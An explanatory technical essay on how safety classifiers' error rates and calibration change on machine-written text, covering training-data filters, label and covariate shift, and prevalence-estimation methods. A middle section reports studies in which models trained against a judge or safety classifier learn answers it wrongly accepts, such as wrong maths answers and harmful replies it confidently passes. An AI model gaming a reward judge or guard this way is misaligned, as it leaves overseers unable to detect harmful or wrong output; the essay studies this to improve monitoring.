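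High scores had become so rare that the researchers had to oversample them, and with all three methods combined they had only three texts above 0.75. The raters also judged each continuation in the context of its prompt, which could lower agreement with Perspective. But they did this for every version of the model, so it doesn't easily explain why the gap grew.

Many of the false positives mentioned marginalised groups. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the original model's continuations. Among continuations scoring above 0.5, it appeared in 4.1% of the original model's and 30.2% of those from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. This share could have risen even if the filtered model wrote the word no more often, because removing nine in ten of the other high-scoring texts and none of those containing "gay" would raise it from 4.1% to about 30%. As a rough check, one of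 the researchers read 50 random continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

The derivation does not apply to these results, even though Perspective was both the filter and the guard under test, because it covers a filter applied to the texts that the guard scores. Here, Perspective filtered the documents from which the model learned. If the model had reproduced the filtered documents' scores exactly, none of its text would have scored above 0.05. The filter had therefore never acted directly on the model's high-scoring texts, and there was no guarantee that they would be harmful as often as before.

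The output filter is closer to the derivation. With that filter alone, the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and the human ratings fell from 0.49 to 0.35, while the filtering classifier's correlation changed little, from 0.59 to 0.62. This pattern would be expected if a filter mostly harms other classifiers' calibration, but it is weak evidence because rank correlation doesn't measure calibration and can fall just because fewer toxic texts remain. Steering alone raised Perspective's correlation to 0.59.

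### Filters and guards with different targets

Precision falls most when the filter and the guard screen for the same harm. If the filter does not screen for a kind of harm that the guard covers, harmful texts of that kind pass the filter about as often as harmless ones, so their share of the output hardly changes.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters for training data with three newer guards on sentences from the web. Each guard flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of the 257,210 sentences that passed all four filters. Intellectual property and privacy, which none of the filters covers, accounted for 69% of Llama Guard 3's flags on these sentences.

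The guards and filters also shared some errors. Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge, Qwen3Guard and a list of sexual terms used to filter C4 all flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. In a hand-labelled subset of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 91.3% of what the guards flagged. The researchers chose this subset to contain many disagreements between filters and guards, and they asked whether to remove each sentence from a collection, not whether it was harmful, so the figure doesn't estimate the guards' usual precision.

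### Training against a classifier's score

A filter can only remove text, but training can also make some kinds of text more common. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a classifier scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the best-scoring ones more likely. A harmful answer that the classifier mistakes for a safe one earns as much reward as a harmless answer. Training therefore tends to remove harmful answers faster when the classifier detects them than when it misses them.

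Training can raise the guard's miss rate while making the model safer. Suppose training eliminates 90% of the 800 harmful texts that the guard in the example catches and half of the 200 that it misses. The guard now catches 80 and misses 100, so its miss rate has risen from 20% to 56% even though it misses half as many texts. If training instead makes the missed texts more common, the model may become more harmful in a way that the guard can't detect.

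School mathematics is a clean test because each answer is right or wrong. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small language models, with the reward set by a judge model that estimated whether an answer was correct without seeing the answer key. When the judge accepts a wrong answer, the error corresponds to a guard's miss.

The 3-billion-parameter judge went from accepting 27% of the smaller model's wrong answers to accepting 86%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The 7-billion-parameter judge went from accepting 16% to accepting 47%, and the model's accuracy stayed at 33%. By the end, the judges accepted between 47% and 99% of wrong answers across all twelve pairings of model and judge.

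The evidence is less certain for harmful text. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models against safety classifiers, mainly a commercial one called Jev. They counted the harmful answers that the training classifier had confidently passed as safe, a stricter criterion than an ordinary miss. To identify harmful answers, they used Qwen3Guard, which had no part in the training. The table compares the first 50 training steps with the second half of training, using one run on Llama 3.1 for each kind of reward.

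| Reward | Harmful share of answers | Share of harmful answers confidently passed | Confidently passed harm, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Jev's yes-or-no verdict | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| WildGuard's probability | 8.8% → 0.4% | 3.1% → 55.2% | 0.27% → 0.21% |

All the answers counted here were to harmful prompts. In the first run, total undetected harm fell by nearly two-thirds, although it made up a larger share of the remaining harm. The total fell in all eleven runs that used Jev's probability, but rose in the run that used the yes-or-no verdict and in a repeat of that run.

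The WildGuard result is the most extreme, but harmful answers had become so rare that the 55.2% is based on only about 60 of them. The measured rate of undetected harm also depends on which model judges the answers. In the same WildGuard run, it was 0.95% of answers when Qwen3Guard was the judge and 2.01% when OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was.

Human labels suggest that all these levels are too high. Two annotators labelled 200 answers from the end of two Jev runs. Of the 60 that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, they judged only 13.3% harmful. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model-based figures overstate the undetected harm seven- to ninefold. The annotators often disagreed, and they labelled no answers from early in training, so their labels can't confirm that the miss rate rose.

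Some developers train models against a guard's score to change how the scores are distributed. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) fine-tuned four models to avoid answers on which a guard was uncertain, and all four gave less harmful answers on average. But a deployer who sees few scores near the threshold on such a model's text can't infer that the guard has become more accurate, because the model was trained to avoid those scores.

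The deployer's guard may also lose accuracy when the developer trained the model against a different guard. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen Team trained a small chat model with a reward that combined Qwen3Guard, a helpfulness score and a refusal penalty. They didn't use Qwen3Guard to test the model, in case it had merely learned to satisfy that guard. WildGuard rated 64.7% of the model's answers safe before training and 98.1% afterwards. A much larger language model, used as a judge, rated 47.5% safe before and 86.5% after.

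If the larger model's verdicts are correct, these figures put a lower limit on WildGuard's miss rate. Before training, 52.5% of answers were harmful and WildGuard flagged 35.3%, so it missed at least 33% of the harmful ones. After training, 13.5% were harmful and WildGuard flagged 1.9%, so it missed at least 86%. The larger model may have applied a stricter standard than WildGuard, in which case the true miss rates would be lower.

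Training a model against Qwen3Guard could also make WildGuard miss more of the model's harmful outputs, because guards tend to miss the same texts. Lee and colleagues found 30 harmful answers in a human-labelled set that Jev had confidently passed. With comparable confidence, Llama Guard 3 passed 15 of these and WildGuard passed 16. If the guards' errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 would have passed about three. Picking a guard that the model's developer did not use therefore reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

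## What unlabelled scores can and cannot reveal

The deployer in the running example scores 10,000 machine-written texts, and the guard flags 2,000 of them, or 20%, up from 12.5% on the human comments. Without labels for the new texts, the deployer can't tell from this increase whether the guard's error rates have changed, and scoring more texts won't help. Any conclusion depends on what the deployer assumes has stayed the same.

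### Four explanations for one flag rate

Each of the last four columns describes a target sample with a flag rate of exactly 20%.

| | Human comments | More harm | More false positives | Less accurate guard | Stable precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 14.6% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 12.5% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 8.4% |
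| Precision | 64% | 80% | 40% | 25% | 64% |
| Harmful share of unflagged texts | 2.3% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Flag rate | 12.5% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Under "more harm", the language model writes harmful text twice as often as the commenters did, and the guard works as well as before. Under "more false positives", harmful text is no more common than before, but the guard wrongly flags 1,200 harmless texts instead of 450 and misses half of the harmful ones. Under "stable precision", a flagged text is as likely to be harmful as a flagged comment was, and an unflagged text is as likely to be harmful as an unflagged comment was.

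These cases call for different responses. If the model is writing more harmful text, the deployer should work on the model. If the guard is flagging more harmless text, the deployer could raise the threshold, but the less accurate guard already misses half of the harmful texts and would then miss even more.

The flag rate depends on prevalence, the miss rate and the false-positive rate, so the deployer has one equation with three unknowns. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) counts the possibilities for a test of ten items. Before the classifier answers, there are 286 possible combinations of prevalence and numbers of correct answers in each class. Once it has put four items in one class and six in the other, 35 remain. For 2,000 flags among 10,000 texts, the same reasoning leaves about 16 million combinations, ranging from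 the guard making no mistakes to every decision being wrong.

A deployer can count the texts that score about 0.8 but, without labels, can't tell what share of them is harmful. The same is true of every other score, so looking at scores instead of flags still doesn't reveal the error rates.

An unchanged flag rate would not show that the error rates are unchanged either, because changes in prevalence and in the error rates can cancel out, as they nearly did for Perspective between GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's texts.

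### Label shift and covariate shift

There are two ways to write the joint distribution of score and label, which gives the share of texts with each combination of the two:

P(score, label) = P(score) × P(label | score)

P(score, label) = P(label) × P(score | label)

The first formula multiplies the score distribution by the calibration curve. The second multiplies the share of texts in each class by that class's score distribution. If we use flags instead of scores in the example, both formulas show that 8% of comments are harmful and flagged, the first from 12.5% × 64% and the second from 10% × 80%. Wu and Resnick classify methods by whether they carry over the calibration curve or the two class-conditional score distributions from the source to the target.

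The standard assumptions concern the texts themselves. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, gives their usual definitions:

- **Label shift:** P(label) changes, but P(text | label) doesn't. There may be more harmful texts than before, but they are the same kinds of harmful text, and the harmless texts are the same kinds too.
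- **Covariate shift:** P(text) changes, but P(label | text) doesn't. Different texts occur, but any given text is as likely to be harmful as before.

Label shift, shown in the "more harm" column, changes the proportion of harmful texts but not the distribution of texts within the harmful or harmless class. An unchanged guard always gives the same text the same score, so the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, and so do both error rates.

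Calibration drifts under label shift, because the probability that a text with a given score is harmful depends on prevalence. When prevalence rises from 10% to 20%, the odds of harm at every score grow by a factor of 2.25. The odds that a flagged text is harmful rise from 64:36 to 80:20, and a score that used to mean a 50% chance of harm now means 69%.

Conversely, if the calibration curve is stable but the distribution of scores changes, each score keeps its meaning as a probability, but the error rates change. In the "stable precision" column, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 8.4% and the miss rate falls from 20% to 12.5%. A deployer who asks whether the guard "still works" therefore has to say whether they mean its error rates or its calibration.

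If the scores have changed by more than chance, then the error rates, the calibration curve or both have changed, but the change in scores doesn't show which. If neither had changed, the prevalence would still be 10%, because the two together determine it, and the scores would have the same distribution as before.

### Why covariate shift doesn't fix the calibration curve

Covariate shift can change the calibration curve even though each text keeps its own chance of being harmful. As *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) shows, the curve's height at a given score is the average chance of harm among all texts with that score. That average can change when the mix of texts changes.

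Suppose a guard gives a score of 0.8 both to insults, 90% of which raters find harmful, and to friendly remarks with swear words, 10% of which they find harmful. If insults make up three-quarters of the comments scoring 0.8, 70% of those comments are harmful. If insults make up a quarter of the chatbot answers scoring 0.8, 30% of those answers are harmful. The curve at 0.8 is therefore 40 percentage points lower for the chatbot answers, even though raters judge each kind of text the same way in both cases.

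Label shift still holds after a guard reduces each text to a score, but covariate shift may not. Tasche (2022) calls covariate shift "fragile" for this reason in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, and proves that it holds for every possible change in the mix of source texts only if the score is a sufficient statistic. This means that someone who knows the score would learn nothing more about harm by reading the text. Real guards don't meet this condition, because people who read the texts can correct the guards' mistakes.

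Some changes still leave the curve intact. The previous section showed this for a filter that uses only the guard's own score.

Stable precision requires both a stable curve and flagged texts with the same average chance of harm as before. If more of the flagged texts now score close to 1, precision rises even though the curve is unchanged. In an example with two overlapping bell curves, Tasche estimated the target's prevalence from the source's precision, as in the "stable precision" column, and the estimate was wrong across the range of thresholds. A deployer who assumes a stable curve should therefore apply it to each score, not just to the flag rate.

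### What a wrong assumption costs

Wu and Resnick used simulated data to measure the error caused by making the wrong assumption. In each simulation, they generated 20,000 source items and 20,000 target items, each with a score and a true label, and estimated the target's prevalence under both assumptions. In half of the simulations, the class-conditional score distributions stayed fixed while prevalence rose from 20% to 60%. In the other half, the calibration curve stayed fixed while the scores rose. They ran each kind of simulation with a strong classifier, which separated the classes well, and with a weak one.

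| What stayed fixed | Classifier | True prevalence | Estimate assuming fixed class-conditional distributions | Estimate assuming a fixed curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional distributions | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Class-conditional distributions | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

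Estimates made under the right assumption were good even with a weak classifier. Under the wrong assumption, they were off by three to seven points with a strong classifier and by 36 to 65 points with a weak one.

The 98% estimate came from a classifier whose calibration curve was nearly flat. An item with the lowest possible score had about a 27% chance of being positive, and one with the highest had about 38%. Positive and negative items therefore had very similar scores, so if their score distributions stayed fixed, only a very large rise in prevalence could explain a large rise in scores.

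The running example shows why the two assumptions diverge for a weak guard:

- Under label shift, the change in prevalence is the change in flag rate *divided by* (recall − false-positive rate), which is 7.5 / 0.75 = 10 points.
- Under stable precision, it is the change in flag rate *multiplied by* (precision − harmful share of unflagged texts), which is 7.5 × 0.617 = 4.6 points.

The two estimates agree for a perfect guard, because both brackets equal 1. When the guard is very weak, both brackets are close to 0, so the first assumption greatly exaggerates any change in the flag rate and the second almost hides it.

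A strong guard protects well against choosing the wrong one of these two assumptions, but it helps less when both are wrong. One of the two properties stayed exactly fixed in every simulation, but neither does in the "more false positives" column, where the true prevalence of 10% is lower than both estimates, 20% and 14.6%. A guard that was strong on comments may also be weak on machine text.

### Rated text and prompted text

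Wu and Resnick suggest choosing an assumption by asking whether the label causes the features or the reverse. A disease causes its symptoms, so an epidemic produces more patients with the same symptoms, which is label shift. With toxicity, the features cause the label, because readers see the words and then judge them. This suggests covariate shift, but a stable calibration curve needs a further assumption.

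Wu and Resnick tried both assumptions on real comments about news stories. They used Perspective's scores and crowd-workers' labels for about 3,460 comments from August 2021 to estimate how common toxic comments were in each week of 2022. Late in the year, Twitter appeared less toxic than Reddit if they assumed fixed class-conditional distributions, but more toxic if they assumed a fixed curve. One curve may not fit all human text, since a Perspective score of 0.5 in the labelled comments meant a higher chance of toxicity on YouTube than on Twitter or Reddit.

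In May 2022 Perspective began giving many comments lower scores. Estimates based on fixed class-conditional distributions fell sharply, while those based on a fixed curve changed little. People had probably not become much more polite that month, so Wu and Resnick count this in favour of the fixed curve. But this is weak evidence, because estimates based on a fixed curve tend to change little even when prevalence changes. They also propose running two independent classifiers and preferring the assumption under which their estimates agree. This check has the same flaw, because two weak classifiers would agree under a fixed curve, with both estimates close to the source prevalence.

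If a user asks a model for something hateful and the model complies, the request largely determines both the label and the text. A rise in the share of such requests to the same model could look much like label shift. But a change of author, whether from people to a model or from one model to another, also changes how harmful and harmless texts are written, which violates the label shift assumption.

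Both assumptions fail in the hate-speech study by Shen and colleagues when GPT-3.5's texts are the source and GPT-4's are the target, because Perspective's error rates and precision both changed. A deployer who knew only the flag rate for GPT-4's texts would have estimated that about 65% of them were hateful by assuming label shift, or about 68% by assuming stable precision. Both estimates were more than double the true figure of 31%, so agreement between them doesn't show that either assumption is right.

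Label shift is most plausible when the model and prompt style stay the same and only the share of harmful requests changes. A stable curve is most plausible when texts were selected by the guard's own score. Moving from human comments to chatbot answers meets neither condition.

### Why no method works for every shift

More unlabelled data and better statistics cannot by themselves reveal a classifier's accuracy on new text. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that even someone with perfect knowledge of the labelled source distribution and unlimited unlabelled target data can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if their assumptions leave exactly one possible value of P(label | text) for the target texts.

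For the proof, suppose two versions of P(label | text) both fit everything the person knows but differ on some texts. A classifier could call a text harmless wherever the first version gives the higher chance of harm, and harmful wherever the second does. It would make more mistakes if the first version is true than if the second is. The observed data are the same in both cases, so any method must give the same estimate of the error rate, which is wrong in at least one of them.

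So no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the same unlabelled data could result from label shift or covariate shift, with a different error rate in each case. Similarly, in the running example, 8% of the guard's decisions are wrong under "more harm" and 9% under "stable precision".

The four explanations in the table imply very different error rates without requiring a specially built guard. This addresses the objection that the proof uses a classifier built to expose the disagreement, while the errors of a deployer's particular guard might balance out.

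A better objection is that real shifts may be easier to handle than the worst case. In the same paper, Garg and colleagues propose a method based on thresholded confidence. It was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods on image and text benchmarks, though they accept that it must fail on some shifts. The theorem rules out a method that always works, but it does not determine how often a given method works in practice.

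The deployer also can't avoid the theorem by estimating a different quantity that sounds easier. Moreo proved that calibrating a classifier, estimating prevalence and predicting accuracy are equivalent problems, in the sense that a perfect method for one would solve the other two. For example, a method that could find the prevalence in any group of texts could be applied to the flagged texts to give precision, or to all texts with one score to give a point on the calibration curve. The method has to work on such subgroups because overall prevalence doesn't determine precision. Overall prevalence is 10% under both "more false positives" and "less accurate guard", but precision is 40% in one and 25% in the other.

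Recent papers have found the same limit in other settings. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), which studies models that rank shares, proves that no statistic computed from the scores alone can detect concept shift better than chance. In concept shift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated such changes in two domains, and all of its label-free measures stayed at exactly zero. A guard's deployer could face concept shift if the definition of harm changed while the chatbot's answers stayed the same.

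*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies guarantees that hold for each class separately. These are closer to what a deployer needs, because the miss rate is measured only on harmful texts. The classifiers return a set of plausible labels, which should contain the right one for, say, 90% of the items in every class.

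Two possible targets can have identical unlabelled data but different labels. In one, the classifier easily recognises every item of a certain class. In the other, some items of that class are among those that look unlike it. To be safe in both cases, a method without labels must include the class in its prediction sets for the unusual items too, which makes the sets needlessly large if the first target is the real one. Similarly, a guard would need a threshold low enough for the worst case, which would produce many false positives if the worst case isn't true.

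Their experiments show how an average can hide such failures. When they moved an image classifier from clip art to photographs, with a single threshold for all 65 classes, the prediction sets contained the right label 98.1% of the time overall, but only 19.2% of the time for the worst class. Harmful text is usually the rarer class, so a guard's overall accuracy could also hide a high miss rate.

Some label-free detectors come with guarantees, but under narrow conditions. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) proved that their detector, which monitors models for tabular data, gives a signal when the shift is severe enough. They checked the theorem's condition on ten benchmarks and none met it, although the detector often worked well in practice.

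### What the scores can rule out

Unlabelled scores can sometimes rule out label shift. In the example, under label shift, the flag rate must be between 5%, when every text is harmless, and 80%, when every text is harmful. A flag rate of 3% or 90% in a large sample would therefore show that label shift does not hold.

Checking a second threshold gives a stricter test. Suppose at a threshold of 0.9 the guard flagged 50% of harmful comments and 1% of harmless ones. If label shift has raised prevalence to 20%, the guard should flag 0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 1% = 10.8% of the machine texts at this threshold. If it flags 16%, something other than prevalence has changed.

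Passing the test doesn't prove label shift. Suppose prevalence is still 10%, but 1,000 of the 9,000 harmless texts contain friendly swearing and get the same spread of scores as harmful comments. The overall distribution of scores is then the same as if 2,000 texts were harmful. This could produce the "more false positives" column, and no analysis of the scores could distinguish it from "more harm".

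A deployer can't use unlabelled scores to test whether the calibration curve is stable. Any score distribution is compatible with any curve, because multiplying the two always gives a valid joint distribution of scores and labels.

Scores are more informative when the deployer knows something else about the target. If the deployer has good reason to believe that at most 10% of the machine texts are harmful, then at most 1,000 of the 2,000 flags can be correct. Precision is then at most 50%, and the false-positive rate is at least 1,000 out of 9,000, or 11.1%, more than double its value on the comments. These bounds require no assumption about which kind of shift occurred.

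The deployer can also assume a range for each error rate instead of a single value. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) did this for Covid-19 testing early in the pandemic, when nobody knew exactly how accurate the tests were. The resulting bounds on the fatality rate were wide, but they ruled out values as low as flu's.

Suppose the guard's recall on machine text is between 70% and 90% and its false-positive rate is between 3% and 10%. A flag rate of 20% then implies a prevalence between 12.5% and 25.4% and a precision between 56% and 89%. These results depend on the assumed ranges, and labelled studies on other models may not be a reliable way to estimate those ranges. Perspective's false-positive rate nearly tripled between GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's texts, so a deployer who assumed it would at most double would have excluded the true rate.

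## Estimating prevalence under label shift

A deployer who assumes label shift can estimate how much machine text is harmful without reading any of it. Under that assumption, the guard's miss rate and false-positive rate are the same as those the deployer measured on human comments, so prevalence is the only unknown in the flag-rate equation. Precision and the calibration curve then follow from the prevalence. The method can't show whether the error rates have changed, because it assumes they haven't.

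### Solving for prevalence

The standard method is black-box shift estimation. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduced the name, which refers to the method needing only a classifier's outputs. In the paper's motivating example, a classifier finds pneumonia in 0.1% of chest X-rays for several months and then in 5% of them in January. The true January rate may not be 5%, because the classifier makes mistakes. After submitting the paper, the researchers learned that epidemiologists had published a forerunner of the method in 1966.

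In the running example, where the guard flags 20% of the machine texts, the method has three steps:

1. On the source sample, find the share of comments with each combination of decision and label. Here 8% are harmful and flagged, 4.5% harmless and flagged, 2% harmful and unflagged, and 85.5% harmless and unflagged. These four numbers form the confusion matrix.
2. On the target sample, count the decisions: 20% flagged and 80% unflagged.
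3. Find the two weights that turn the first set of numbers into the second. A weight is the number of times as common a class is in the target as in the source.

The third step means solving two equations:

0.08 × (harmful weight) + 0.045 × (harmless weight) = 0.20

0.02 × (harmful weight) + 0.855 × (harmless weight) = 0.80

The harmful weight is 2 and the harmless weight is 0.889. Harmful text is twice as common as before, so its prevalence has risen from 10% to 20%. A classifier with more classes needs one equation per class. With two classes, the system reduces to a single formula:

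prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

This gives (20% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 20%, as before.

Besides label shift, the method requires that every class in the target also occurs in the source and that the equations have a single solution. For a guard, the second condition means recall must differ from the false-positive rate. The guard doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated, but a weak one gives imprecise estimates. At a threshold of 0.7, Perspective caught only 2.7% of the toxic chatbot messages in the study by Lin and colleagues and flagged almost no harmless ones. Dividing by 0.027 would multiply any error in the flag rate by 37. When flags are this rare, Lipton and colleagues suggest replacing recall, the false-positive rate and the flag rate in the formula with the guard's average scores on harmful, harmless and target texts, respectively.

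The estimate approaches the true prevalence as both samples grow. For two classes, its standard error is approximately given by:

(standard error)² = [V(flag rate) + p² × V(recall) + (1 − p)² × V(false-positive rate)] ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)²

Here p is the target's prevalence and V is the squared standard error of each measured rate. With 10,000 texts in each sample, the standard error in the example is about 0.7 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 18.7% to 21.3%. This interval covers only sampling error and can't be used to check whether label shift holds.

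### Choosing comments to label

How a deployer picks comments to label can ruin the estimate even when label shift holds. Moderators often label high-scoring comments first. Wu and Resnick warn that such a sample distorts the class-conditional score distributions, and therefore both error rates.

Suppose the deployer labels all 1,250 flagged comments in the example but only a tenth of the unflagged ones. The labelled sample then contains 800 flagged and 20 unflagged harmful comments, and 450 flagged and 855 unflagged harmless ones. Recall appears to be 98% instead of 80%, and the false-positive rate appears to be 34% instead of 5%. With these rates and a flag rate of 20%, the formula gives a prevalence of −23%. Counting each labelled comment from the unflagged group ten times corrects this by restoring the original proportions.

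The labelled comments should also be ones the guard was not trained on, since classifiers usually make fewer mistakes on their training data. Lipton and colleagues train on half of their labelled data and measure the confusion matrix on the other half.

### The likelihood method

Black-box shift estimation with a single threshold treats a score of 0.99 like one just above the threshold. An older method uses every score. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, look for the prevalence that makes the observed target data most likely. They assume that each score is the correct probability of harm on the source, and they start from the source prevalence. Each round has two steps:

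1. For every target text, multiply the odds of harm implied by its score by the ratio of the odds at the current prevalence estimate to the odds at the source prevalence. Convert the result back into a probability.
2. Average these probabilities over all target texts. The average is the new prevalence estimate.

The rounds continue until the estimate stops changing. This procedure is an instance of the expectation-maximisation algorithm, in which no round lowers the likelihood of the observed data.

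The running example has only two groups, flagged and unflagged, so a calibrated score is 64% for the first and 2.3% for the second. With 20% of the machine texts flagged, the method proceeds as follows:

| Round | Prevalence at start | Chance of harm if flagged | Chance of harm if unflagged | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 64.0% | 2.3% | 14.6% |
| 2 | 14.6% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 17.4% |
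| 3 | 17.4% | 77.2% | 4.3% | 18.8% |
| 4 | 18.8% | 78.8% | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Limit | 20.0% | 80.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |

The first round uses the source's calibration curve, so it gives 14.6%, the same estimate as under stable precision. Later rounds adjust the curve to match the new prevalence, and the estimate ends at 20%, the value that black-box shift estimation gives directly.

Saerens and colleagues compared their likelihood method with the confusion-matrix method on artificial data. They trained on two equally common classes and varied the share of one class in the test data. When its true share was 10%, the likelihood method estimated 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method 18.1%. When it was 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. On three medical datasets with a true share of 20%, the likelihood method was closer on two and the confusion-matrix method on one.

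On the artificial data, both methods gave estimates too close to the training share of 50%. The confusion-matrix method may have done so partly because the researchers measured the matrix on the training data, which can make a classifier look more accurate than it is. The formula then subtracts too small a false-positive rate and overestimates a rare class. The comparison therefore put the confusion-matrix method at an unnecessary disadvantage.

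### Why the likelihood method needs calibrated scores

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that black-box shift estimation and the likelihood method do nearly the same thing. Both reduce each text to a summary, then look for the mixture of harmful and harmless source texts whose summaries best match those of the target texts. The summary is the classifier's decision in black-box shift estimation and its score in the likelihood method.

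The likelihood method provably finds the right prevalence, given enough data, if the classifier is calibrated on the source and its confusion matrix satisfies the same condition as before. The method doesn't use source labels when it runs, so it can't correct for miscalibration, such as a score of 0.84 that really meant a probability of 64%. Black-box shift estimation doesn't have this weakness because it measures the classifier's error rates on labelled text.

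The guard in the example overstates harm, with an average score of 0.84 for flagged comments and 0.05 for unflagged ones. If every text has the average score of its group and the source prevalence is 10%, the likelihood method estimates that 36% of the machine texts are harmful, whereas label shift implies 20%. It estimates 22% for the human comments, although only 10% are labelled harmful. A deployer can check for this error by running the method on labelled comments not used for calibration. If the estimate isn't close to the known prevalence, the scores need recalibrating.

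With calibrated scores, the likelihood method is usually more precise than black-box shift estimation. In experiments on artificial data and images, Garg and colleagues found that its mean squared error could be two to ten times lower. When they gave the likelihood method only the classifier's decisions, calibrated with the confusion matrix, it did about as well as black-box shift estimation, so its advantage had come from the detail in the scores.

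A more detailed curve also needs more labelled examples. Garg and colleagues found that sorting scores into more bins steadily reduced the error, but they knew the true probabilities in that experiment. They warn that when the number of labelled examples is fixed, a curve with too many bins may fit chance patterns.

A deployer can also use several thresholds without calibrating the scores. Wu and Resnick describe an older technique called median sweep, which estimates prevalence at each possible threshold and takes the median. It makes the same label-shift assumption and has no firm theoretical justification, but it has worked well on some datasets.

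### Updating the estimate text by text

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) estimates prevalence by assigning texts to classes and counting them, rather than by averaging probabilities. The method first assigns the texts the classifier is most confident about to their more likely class and counts the classes. It then takes the remaining texts in order of falling confidence. For each one, it corrects the probability using the current count, assigns the text to a class and updates the count. Finally, it corrects and counts all the texts again.

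Since only the more likely class matters, small calibration errors often have no effect. The researchers tested the method on two collections of images with ten classes each. These are the errors for one collection at a moderate shift, with 2,500 labelled images for calibration:

| Mean squared error of the weights, × 1,000 | Uncalibrated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix | 2.55 | 1.47 |
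| Likelihood | 3.37 | 1.23 |
| Incremental | 2.83 | 0.57 |

This version of the confusion-matrix method pulls the weights towards 1, which means no change. It was the most accurate of the three methods on uncalibrated scores. The calibration method was temperature scaling with an extra adjustment for each class. Plain temperature scaling helped much less, probably because it can't correct a classifier's bias towards one class.

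The incremental method suits classifiers that are nearly certain about most items of every class, but guards are often nearly certain only about harmless text. Zhang and colleagues set the size of the starting group by the lowest recall of any class, which is 80% in the running example, so the group would contain the 8,000 most confident decisions. These would all be unflagged texts, and the initial count of harmful texts would be zero. The correction would multiply every later text's odds of harm by zero, so the final estimate would be 0%.

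The researchers recommend a different starting group, such as one based on average recall, when a classifier is very inaccurate for some classes. That would give 20% here, but only because the guard's 400 false positives and 400 misses happen to cancel at this prevalence. A guard with finer scores would put some harmful texts in the starting group, but assigning each text to its more likely class still tends to undercount harm when most harmful texts look ambiguous.

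### Correcting the scores

Once the deployer has an estimate of prevalence, one multiplication corrects every calibrated score:

odds of harm on the target = odds on the source × (odds at the target prevalence ÷ odds at the source prevalence)

If prevalence falls from 10% to 1%, the prior odds that a text is harmful fall from 1:9 to 1:99, so the correction divides every text's odds by 11. A score that corresponded to a 90% chance of harm on comments now corresponds to 45%. The ranking stays the same because all the odds are divided by the same number.

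If the deployer corrects the scores but keeps the flagging threshold at 0.5, only texts with an original probability above about 92% still get flagged. This raises both precision and the miss rate. Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern when they corrected their classifiers after an extreme shift. Accuracy rose slightly, but average recall across the classes fell substantially. A deployer who wants corrected probabilities without missing more harmful texts should lower the threshold using the same formula.

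The source prevalence in the formula must be the one for which the scores are calibrated. If the deployer fitted a calibration curve on the source sample, this is the prevalence in that sample. For a guard's raw scores, it may be a different value. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) uses the term "implicit prior" for the class shares that are consistent with a model's own probabilities.

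Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on data that was half toxic. Suppose 70% of the comments scoring 0.7 in that data were toxic, and 1% of a chatbot's answers are harmful. With 50% as the original prevalence, the formula gives a 2.3% chance that an answer scoring 0.7 is harmful. If a deployer replaced the 50% with 10%, the prevalence in their own comments, the formula would give 17.5%.

### Calibration error without target labels

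The same correction works on a whole calibration curve. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) sorts source texts into bins by score and measures the harmful share of each bin. It then multiplies the harmful and harmless shares by their respective weights and rescales them to add up to 1. In the running example, this raises the flagged bin's harmful share from 64% to 80%.

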